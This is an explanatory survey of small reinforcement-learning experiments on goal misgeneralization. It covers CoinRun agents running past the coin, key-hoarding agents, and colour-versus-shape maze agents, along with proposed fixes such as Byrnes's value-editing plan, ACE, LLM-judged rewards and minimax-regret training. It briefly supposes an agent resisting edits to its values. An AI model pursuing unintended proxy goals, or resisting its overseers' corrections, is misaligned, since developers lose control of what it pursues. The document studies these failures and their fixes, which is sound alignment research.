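# Small-scale reinforcement-learning experiments on making agents value a designated concept

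## What it means to make an agent value a concept

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the outcome is scored by a rule the designers wrote, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, some researchers have used very small agents to study whether designers can choose one feature of an agent's world, such as a coin or a diamond, and make the agent pursue it rather than something that merely accompanied it during training.

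The worlds in these experiments are mazes, simple video games and gridworlds (boards of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time). Training an agent in them takes little compute, and they are easy to alter, so a researcher can move the coin and watch where the agent goes. Researchers study them in the hope that developers could one day choose a concept such as human flourishing or human control and get a powerful system to value it for its own sake.

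### Policies, rewards and critics

At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The policy is the rule or network that maps observations to actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. After the action, the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent is trained to get a high total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less because a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

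The value function, or critic, estimates the discounted total of future reward from a given situation. This technical sense of "value" differs from the everyday sense, as when people say that somebody values honesty. Much of the argument over these experiments is about how far the technical sense can substitute for the everyday one.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move them, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, is an average over the N steps in a batch of experience:

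$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)$$

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives to action a in situation s, and A_i is the advantage of the i-th action, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic's forecast. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes several such updates on each batch of experience. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1, to limit how much a single batch can change the policy.

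A standard PPO agent does not learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will change and what actions will do. Its critic helps compute the advantages during training, but afterwards the policy alone picks the actions. Other agents learn a world model and use its predictions to choose actions. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), treats this as the first fundamental distinction among reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it matters for working out where an agent's goal is located. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes writes that without a world model, foresighted planning may or may not arise inside the network. In the model-based agents he has in mind, the designers build planning in, and the world model and value function are separate structures in the computer's memory, so one can locate each even without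 being able to interpret its contents.

### A coin at the right-hand wall

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1, at the left end of a five-cell corridor, and a coin always lies in cell 5, against the right-hand wall. Stepping onto the coin gives the only reward, which is 1, and ends the episode. A policy that heads for the coin wherever it lies and a policy that heads right and ignores coins both take the same four steps and collect the reward in every episode. More training episodes would not distinguish the two policies, because they choose the same move in every situation that training contains.

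The same is true of the critic. With γ at 0.9, the correct forecasts for cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A critic that uses the distance to the coin gets all four exactly right, and so does one that uses the distance to the wall.

Something other than the reward must break the tie. It may be the network's architecture, its initial weights, or the fact that one feature is easier to detect than the other. Byrnes describes a mechanism he calls "Finders Keepers". These systems learn from prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward its value estimate predicted. Once a feature predicts the reward well, the error disappears and learning stops, so the first feature credited with the reward tends to keep that credit. If the agent in the corridor first learns to value "further right", it may never come to value "coin". The same mechanism counts against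 the common assumption that a trained agent pursues reward itself. Reward shapes what the agent pursues, but the agent need not have any goal about reward.

Placing the coin in cell 2 and starting the agent in cell 3 shows which policy training has produced. The agent steps left if it pursues the coin and right if it pursues the wall. In this report, the coin is the target concept, the feature that the designers want the agent to pursue; "right" is a proxy, a feature that accompanied the coin in training; and the altered corridor is a separating test. An agent that walks to the wall and leaves the coin behind shows goal misgeneralization, which is skilled pursuit of an unintended goal outside training even though the training reward was correct. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun behaved similarly.

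Placing the coin in varied positions during training rules out "right" as the learned goal, but the agent could still learn to value "the round yellow thing" or "whatever ends the episode" instead of the coin. Designers can vary the training to rule out such alternatives, but only the ones they think of.

### Writing the value in by hand

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, proposed editing the goal directly into the value function instead of relying on reward to pick it out. The plan is for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human competence) that has a world model and learns somewhat as a human brain does.

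In Byrnes's example, somebody you admire enormously tells you that the moon is wonderful. You then spend more time looking at the moon, you might collect moon trading cards, and you would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain produces thoughts, another part assigns each thought a value, and the remark has raised the value of the concept "moon". As a simplification, he treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. To use invented numbers, if "moon" has a value of 9, "poster" and "wall" each have a value of 0, and the weights are equal, the thought of a moon poster on the wall has a value of 3. Raising the value of one concept therefore raises the value of every plan that includes it.

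For a machine the procedure runs in this order:

1. The developers train the agent until its world model contains the concept, here "human flourishing". Byrnes expects an agent that has seen enough human language to have formed it.
2. They find the internal activity that stands for the concept. They might show the agent videos and record which units respond when a character says the words, then study when else those units are active and what they connect to.
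3. They edit the value function so that this activity receives a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero.
4. The agent plans as before, but it now favours thoughts and plans to the degree that they activate the chosen concept.

Setting the value of everything else to zero is probably unworkable. An all-knowing planner would recharge its battery because it could work out that doing so eventually serves human flourishing, but a real agent needs to assign some value directly to useful steps. Byrnes suggests letting the old values decay while the learning algorithm assigns new ones to whatever turns out to serve flourishing. But nothing in the code would mark recharging as a means and flourishing as an end, and he concedes that the agent might, on reflection, pursue the means at the expense of flourishing. He hopes the derived values will stay smaller than the value of flourishing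 itself.

Byrnes thinks such an agent would not persuade itself that flourishing abounds. A plan to tamper with its own beliefs is itself a thought, so the agent's current value function would score it, and that function assigns high value to flourishing, not to the belief in it. This seems right, but it depends on step 2, because if the edited units represent images of happy people, faked images would also score well.

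### Why the plan is mediocre

Byrnes himself raises most of the objections, starting with the choice of concept. He picked human flourishing as an example because it can be matched fairly well against real situations. He passed over "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, because he has no idea what a good match to it would look like. He also passed over "I am being corrigible and helpful" (a corrigible agent accepts correction from its overseers). That concept refers to the agent's own sincere helpfulness, so videos of other people do not help. Unless researchers can read the network well, they must catch the agent being sincerely helpful, and its actions look the same if it is helpful for ulterior reasons. This problem is also relevant to any attempt to use human control as the concept.

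The units found in step 2 may also not represent what the developers think they do. They might represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or that event in a video. Edge cases are another problem. An agent devoted to human flourishing might prevent people from becoming something slightly other than human, because the result would match the concept less well. Timing is also a problem, because the agent has to understand the concept before it becomes willing and able to resist the edit.

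The objection that has gained the most weight with Byrnes over time concerns learning. A concept in a world model is a bundle of associations, and the bundle changes as the agent learns more and considers unfamiliar plans. Features that always occurred together may no longer do so, and the agent then somehow settles what it cares about. The 2023 plan offers no control over that process. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because he has no strong reason to believe either that it would work or that it would fail, and because even success would mean a future much better than the present but not the best one available.

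Byrnes has since become more pessimistic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he added that developers would also have to alter the learning algorithm so that the inserted desire could never fade and no other could grow comparably strong. Even then, he wrote, the motivation would rest on "shifting sand". He also warned that "human flourishing" only seems to extend smoothly to new cases. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good", so people who ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing consult their own moral reactions. An agent without those reactions has only the associations. A commenter objected that current language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up in training. Byrnes's answer to a similar objection is that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases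 are less unfamiliar than they look. Neither point settles what happens in a truly new situation.

By the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he judged that this type of plan has "severe issues" that might not be solvable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he is much more pessimistic about it than about designing a reward function modelled on human social instincts. He still has ideas for installing certain targets, provided they are something like atomic, concrete, checkable against an immediate ground truth, or tied to people's feelings. A coin is about as atomic and concrete as a target can be, while human flourishing is neither. Experiments with coins therefore test an easy case, so a failure would be stronger evidence against the plan than a success would be for it.

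The small agents are also built differently from the ones Byrnes describes. He compares his plan with a similar one by John Wentworth, "Just Retarget the Search" (2022). Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to occupy separate structures, while Wentworth expects one large learned structure that contains both. A PPO policy is closer to Wentworth's picture. It has no separate structure for values, so anyone who wants to change its goal by hand must first find the goal in the network.

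### Steering, installing and four questions

Researchers can change what a trained agent pursues either by activation steering or by installing a value. Activation steering edits the network's activations, the numbers that its units take while it processes an input, but leaves the weights alone, so the old behaviour returns when the editing stops. Installing a value means training the agent so that it pursues the target concept without further intervention. Byrnes would edit the value function directly instead of training it, but he wants the same kind of lasting result. A steering experiment can show that a network contains something like a movable goal, but not that anybody has given the network a new one.

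The corridor and the objections to Byrnes's plan suggest four questions to put to every experiment:

1. Did the researchers pick out the concept they intended, or a neighbour of it, such as the spoken words instead of the thing?
2. Does the agent pursue the target concept in a separating test?
3. Does the pursuit last once the researchers stop intervening and the reward stops arriving?
4. Does it survive further learning, including learning that changes the concept itself?

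An agent can pass the third test and fail the fourth. If a coin-seeking agent's weights are frozen and the reward is removed, the agent will keep seeking coins indefinitely, because nothing in it can change. Suppose instead that the agent keeps learning after the reward is removed, that its critic forecasts 1 for the cell next to the coin, and that each update halves the gap between forecast and result. The forecast falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and is about 0.06 after four visits. Ordinary reinforcement learning erases a value that reward no longer supports, which is why Byrnes wants to tamper with the updating as well as the value.

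### What behaviour can show

A separating test rules out more when the agent fails than when it succeeds. If the agent can plainly see and reach the coin in cell 2 but walks to the wall instead, the coin does not govern its choice there. Without evidence that the agent can see and reach the coin, the failure may reflect incompetence rather than a misdirected goal. An agent that turns left for the coin is not following "go right", but it may be following "yellow", "nearest object", or some mixture of features that no test has yet separated. Each further test removes a few candidates from what is an open-ended list.

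Behaviour is even weaker evidence of why an agent pursues something. An agent that seeks coins for their own sake acts the same as one that seeks them as a means to something else, as long as coins remain a good means. A desire can also exist before it has affected anything. Byrnes gives the example of his wish to visit Paris, where he has never been. He treats desires as parts of the mechanism that produces decisions rather than a summary of how the agent acts. On this view, what an agent values is a fact about the inside of its network.

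Researchers who examine an agent's internals still need behavioural tests. A unit that responds whenever a coin is in view may only be detecting the coin. To find out whether it has anything to do with the agent's goal, they have to alter its activity and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

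## CoinRun: agents that learned the wrong goal, and attempts to correct them

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past lava and moving monsters to reach a single coin. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or if 1,000 steps pass, and only the coin gives reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of jumps. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level, as in the easier five-cell corridor.

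### An agent that runs past the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 standard levels for 200 million time steps. They then ran it in new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as an objective failure if it reached the end without the coin. They first called the second kind an "objective robustness failure" and renamed it "goal misgeneralization" in a later version of the paper.

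A character that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a scripted character that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got the coin in 55.50%. The researchers attribute the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They show one level in which it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Their scores differ considerably from those of Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline, so comparisons within each paper are more informative than comparisons between them.

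In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a cleaner control, running the same agent again with the coin made invisible. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes, on a scale where the coin is worth 10, was almost the same as with a visible coin. An agent cannot head for something it cannot see, so it must have collected coins largely by accident.

The agent here fairly clearly has a wrong goal and hasn't simply broken down, since it crosses a level full of hazards to get to the wrong place. For less clear cases, Koch and colleagues tried a formal test. They computed how probable a path would be if a goal-seeking agent had produced it, averaging over all the squares that might be the goal. They also computed how probable it would be under simple rules that pick a move from whatever lies directly ahead. In a 20×20 gridworld, a path to the goal's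 old location after the goal had moved received a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, the same as a path to the real goal. A randomly wandering path received 0.067. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### The critic and the policy learned different proxies

The agent's critic had also learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues compared its forecasts on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the forecast highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

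The policy learned a different goal from the critic, even though the critic's forecasts helped to train it. The researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. The critic's forecast peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, so a policy seeking the highest forecast would have stopped there or come back after overshooting. Instead, the character walked straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The researchers describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy": the critic learned "be at the wall" instead of "get the coin", and the policy learned "move right" instead of "be at the wall".

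This is understandable, because during training moving right had always brought the character closer to the wall. But it matters for any plan to install a value by editing the critic. In a finished PPO agent, the policy alone picks the actions, so such an edit wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. If training then continued with the edited critic, the policy could learn a proxy for the new value, just as it did for the old one. Koch and colleagues point out that the policy could learn a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value function. These problems affect Byrnes's plan less, because he has in mind agents that use the value function to score their plans when deciding what to do.

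### Keys that no longer open anything

Moving right is connected to coins only by the layout of the levels. In another game, which Koch and colleagues call Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the target. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. Walking onto a key adds it to the agent's inventory, and walking onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest gives reward.

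The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes contained twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, the number of keys limits the reward, so the agent should collect them all. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are useless. An agent that valued keys according to the number of unopened chests would stop after collecting five keys.

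The trained agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed the reward and so lowered the discounted total. The game displays the inventory as a row of keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these displayed keys while a chest remained unopened. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal because keys are less sparse than chest rewards but still correlated with them in training.

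A rule such as "collect every key in sight, then open the chests" would produce much the same behaviour, so the agent may not be pursuing keys for their own sake. On either reading, it responds to a key's appearance, not its usefulness. It learned how useful a means was under one set of conditions and kept acting on that when the conditions changed. Byrnes worried about this problem when he allowed his hypothetical agent to assign some value directly to recharging its battery.

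Shah and colleagues found a partial version of the same error in a gridworld with apples (+1), monsters that chase the agent (−1 on contact), and shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the most extreme proxy, pursuing only shields, even though apples had given reward in training and shields had not. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations with no monsters left, behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent.

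Anyone who trains an agent to value human control would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The agent would learn many useful ways to support that control, such as asking permission or keeping logs, but some of these would eventually stop supporting it. Training would have to include such cases.

### How much variety is enough

The simplest correction is to vary the coin's position during training. Koch and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels, then tested them all on levels where its position was always random. As the percentage rose, the agents reached the end without the coin less often. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the misgeneralization, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025).

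The share of separating levels needed varies by game and is not always 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built similar gridworld games and varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Standard training kept producing mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Their version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. When the proxy was a dish that was usually under the cheese, 1% was enough.

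They prove a theorem that explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct a goal. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, with rewards scaled so that the best possible return in any level is at most 1. Real training runs never reach the optimum exactly, so the theorem assumes that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can be among those acceptable results. With α at 0.01, an agent that always runs right averages within 0.01 of the optimum, even if it never touches a coin by accident in the separating levels. If ε is 0.02, the training objective doesn't rule this agent out. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on what the network learns most readily, which the theorem doesn't cover.

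Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position evenly across the rightmost part of every training level, rather than placing it anywhere at all in a few levels. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of each level then found coins anywhere in the level, including the left 80%, where it had never seen one. This is better evidence of a coin-related goal than success with coins placed as they were in training. It also answers the suspicion that the original agent could not perceive or reach a coin in the middle of a level, since a small change to the training levels produced agents that did both.

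The fix worked because the experimenters knew that position was the confound. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety, and they note that developers often fail to do so even in image classification. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Even in these games, removing one confound leaves others. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so position could not serve as a proxy, but the agent later chose a yellow star over a red gem.

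The fixed features of training are much harder to list for human control. For example, the overseers in training might always understand what the agent is doing, or always agree with each other. To vary these features, someone has to notice them first, then build situations where they don't hold and specify what the agent should do there.

### ACE: finding the rival goals and asking which is meant

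Armstrong's group tried to remove part of that burden by having the agent find the ambiguity itself. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), is proprietary to the British start-up Aligned AI. Armstrong and colleagues describe its inputs and outputs and say that it uses diversification, which means training several models that all fit the known data but rely on different features. How ACE does this is not public, but DivDis, a published method of the same type, gives one network several outputs and penalises overlap between their predictions on new, unlabelled examples.

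In CoinRun the procedure went as follows:

1. The agent trained on standard levels and recorded which situations had brought reward and which had not. Each record consisted of two successive images and the action taken.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
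4. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The full agent then trained for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with random coins:

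| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the scripted runner |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted runner | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, measured by the margins in the right-hand column. The success rate itself rose by 12.57 points, and the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of those misses may come from monsters and lava rather than from the goal. The paper has no comparison agent that received the true reward in the same levels, which would have shown how many. The behaviour in individual levels is more convincing, because the ACE agent turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed jammed against the wall.

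The result comes from one game with one known confound. That is not enough to establish the solution to goal misgeneralization claimed in the paper's title, or the uses in robotics that Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive and one of the researchers, described to Fortune (2023). As the agent continued to learn, it kept its goal only because the stored candidate supplied the reward that was missing from the game. So the result does not show that the policy would keep pursuing coins after losing all reward.

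The method added two kinds of information about the intended goal. The new levels showed that the coin need not be at the right-hand end, and the human choice supplied one bit, just enough to pick between two candidates. Ten such choices could in principle pick one candidate out of 1,024, so the number of questions need not be a serious obstacle for a richer concept. The harder requirement is that the right candidate be on the list. A person must also be able to recognise it from an example. A picture of the character touching a coin is easy to judge, but an image of people who control an AI system may look the same as one of people who wrongly believe they do. The prudent version uses averaging instead of asking a person to choose, but it works in CoinRun partly because an agent can often get the coin and still reach the end of the level. Averaging helps much less when pursuing one candidate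 goal means sacrificing the other.

### A language model's preferences in the maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, as the judge instead of a person. They used a maze game in which a mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and they varied the size of this region up to 10. During testing, the cheese could be anywhere. When the region is very small, the mouse learns to go to the corner.

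Nait El Barj and Sautory trained an agent for two thirds of a 75-million-step run and then paused. They described the set-up to GPT-4, showed it sample paths, and asked how the learned behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, the responses included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They assume that the designers cannot simply switch to training on mazes with the cheese in varied places, either because no reward is available in the new mazes or because the training environment is fixed.

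They instead ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, collected 158 paths, and formed 1,800 pairs from mazes of equal size. GPT-4 said which path in each pair it preferred. It favoured whichever path came second in 56% of cases, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each step of a path, to predict those preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two paths, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers path 1 is

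$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This gives 0.5 when the totals are equal and about 0.88 when the first path leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit GPT-4's answers. The agent then finished its run in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's reward.

Its test reward exceeded that of an ordinary agent, trained throughout on the game's reward, for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1 because the agent was back in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so the reward model's penalty for going to the corner without the cheese never applied. The advantage shrank with larger regions, where the ordinary agent learned to find the cheese fairly well by itself. When the researchers gave the reward model and the game's reward equal weight, the benefit also disappeared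 for regions smaller than 4.

The method therefore helped when the original training already contained some evidence that the cheese and the corner were different things. Even then, it probably did not make the agent value cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory write that the agent always learned a location rather than a feature, whatever the training method. A higher test reward could come from a weaker tendency to go to the corner and more exploration.

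They also found that GPT-4, which served as the judge, was better at evaluating paths than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, half of which did, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, and the ones it solved took three moves or fewer. Later models have long surpassed GPT-4, but the gap between the two results still supports the hope that a system can supervise behaviour it could not produce.

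The paths were easy to judge, however. The prompt said that the goal was for the mouse to get to the cheese, and the text version of each maze marked the cheese with the number 10, so GPT-4 only had to compare a path's last coordinates with the position of that number. A prompt could also describe an abstract concept such as human control. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about human control and could presumably tell which of two histories contains more of it. But no entry in a record of events marks the point at which humans are in control. The judge would have to infer that from what people knew and could have changed, and the reward model would learn the judge's mistakes.

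### Choosing training levels by regret

ACE and the language-model judge both compensate for a missing reward signal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues start from a correct reward and ask how to find the rare levels in which it would correct the agent's goal. They use regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

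In a standard CoinRun level, an agent that runs right has zero regret. If the coin is behind the agent and worth 1, its regret is 1, ignoring the discount. Standard training averages over all levels, so a few levels like this barely affect the average. Minimax-regret training uses a procedure called an adversary to select the levels where the agent's regret is highest, then trains the agent on those levels. An agent that ignores coins would get more and more levels with the coin behind it until it stopped ignoring them.

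In the ideal case, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is guaranteed to be within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels from the same space, however rare those levels were in the original training distribution. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the adversary always finds the worst case, though the bound weakens only gradually with a weaker adversary. The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over varying the coin by hand.

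Practical adversaries are weaker than the ideal one. The researchers tried two. The simpler one stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps those on which the agent does badly. Both need an estimate of the best achievable return. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other, which the researchers call an oracle, solves the level exactly with a graph algorithm written for the game.

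In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every combination prevented the misgeneralization when 1% of the underlying levels were separating ones, while standard training needed about 10%. ACCEL with the oracle prevented it in all three games at every positive share the researchers tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no separating levels, the adversary had nothing to amplify unless its edits could create some. In a follow-up experiment where edits could create them, ACCEL prevented the misgeneralization.

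Without the oracle, ACCEL did worse than standard training on Keys and Chests. The training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a good return in a separating maze is hard to get by chance. If an agent opens one chest each time in such a maze and has never opened more, the true regret is two chests. The estimated regret is zero, however, because the estimator cannot account for a better outcome that the agent has never reached. The adversary therefore passes over a level that would have corrected the agent.

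Of the three repairs, this one requires the most information about the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the reward has to favour the true goal reliably in the separating levels. Developers must also be able to train the agent in those levels once they have found them. In a maze, the game's code supplies the reward, and generating another level takes almost no effort. For human control, someone would have to simulate situations in which people keep or lose it, and score the agent's conduct correctly in the strangest of them. An adversary would also tend to select levels where the scoring is wrong. If the reward function counted a painted coin as a real one in a few levels, an agent that ignored the painting would show high regret there, and the adversary would keep supplying those levels until the agent pursued painted coins too.

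## Coloured shapes in mazes: which feature the agent comes to value

The CoinRun agent confused an object with its position. An agent can also learn to value the wrong feature of an object's appearance. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent in mazes where the only reward was for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. When they then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

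The reward was consistent with either "yellow things" or "lines" as the goal, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant lines. A plausible explanation for why the agent favoured colour is that colour is easier to learn, because the pixels encode it directly while the network has to compute shape from them. Work on image classifiers supports this. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well, then checked which cue the networks had used. Every architecture they tried on these images relied mainly on colour.

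### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the cause in the maze agents and reached a different answer. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent sees it, so each square of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent often could not have chosen the red line because it could not see it. The colours were also poorly matched, since the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

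Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner version of the maze environment. The maze was always 5×5, the objects had pure colours, and there were no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and watch them for over 10 million episodes.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other, and competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. An agent heading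 for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object first about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original test. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. This is odd if the agents valued yellow, because neither line is yellow.

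Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on the format of the image. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone, and training does not favour either.

In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid sees a green line exactly as it saw the yellow line it trained on. It sees a yellow gem as a gem, and it can't see a red line at all. It should therefore choose the green line over the gem, and the gem over the red line. An agent that relies on the red grid should do the opposite. On this account, some agents that appear to value yellow more than lines would have gone to the line if they could have seen it.

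The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three grids, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why red and green lines gave different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about equal numbers preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids.

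The account does not explain everything. If it were complete, an agent's choice between the green and red lines would closely predict its choice between the gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

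In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the goal. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that grid, so they predicted that the agents would choose a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, which the researchers write that they cannot explain. In discussing another test, they suggest that such agents may mistake green and blue lines for walls. A yellow line is partly green, so the same confusion could have affected this result, but they did not test the idea.

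### The same training with a different seed

The clearest result of the study is that the feature an agent came to prefer depended heavily on the random seed. Some agents chose the green line and others the yellow gem, although all had the same reward, architecture and kind of mazes, and nearly all solved the training task. A designer who looked only at their training scores would have had no reason to expect this difference.

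To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two more seemed to ignore the blue grid. If a disposition appears in one agent in 500, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 18% chance of seeing it.

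Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the 5×5 mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalisations. They expect more complex vision-based agents to have a real preference for colour or shape. They also warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold after retraining with another seed. So a developer who wants to know what a system pursues has to run the separating tests on that system, and can use results from an earlier run of the same code only as a guide.

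### Twelve objects and two stages of training

The effect of the seed is down to luck, but designers control what an agent trains on and in what order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this training history is enough to predict which objects an agent will pursue later. They are ultimately interested in language models, which developers also train in several stages, but they used mazes so that they could vary the history systematically.

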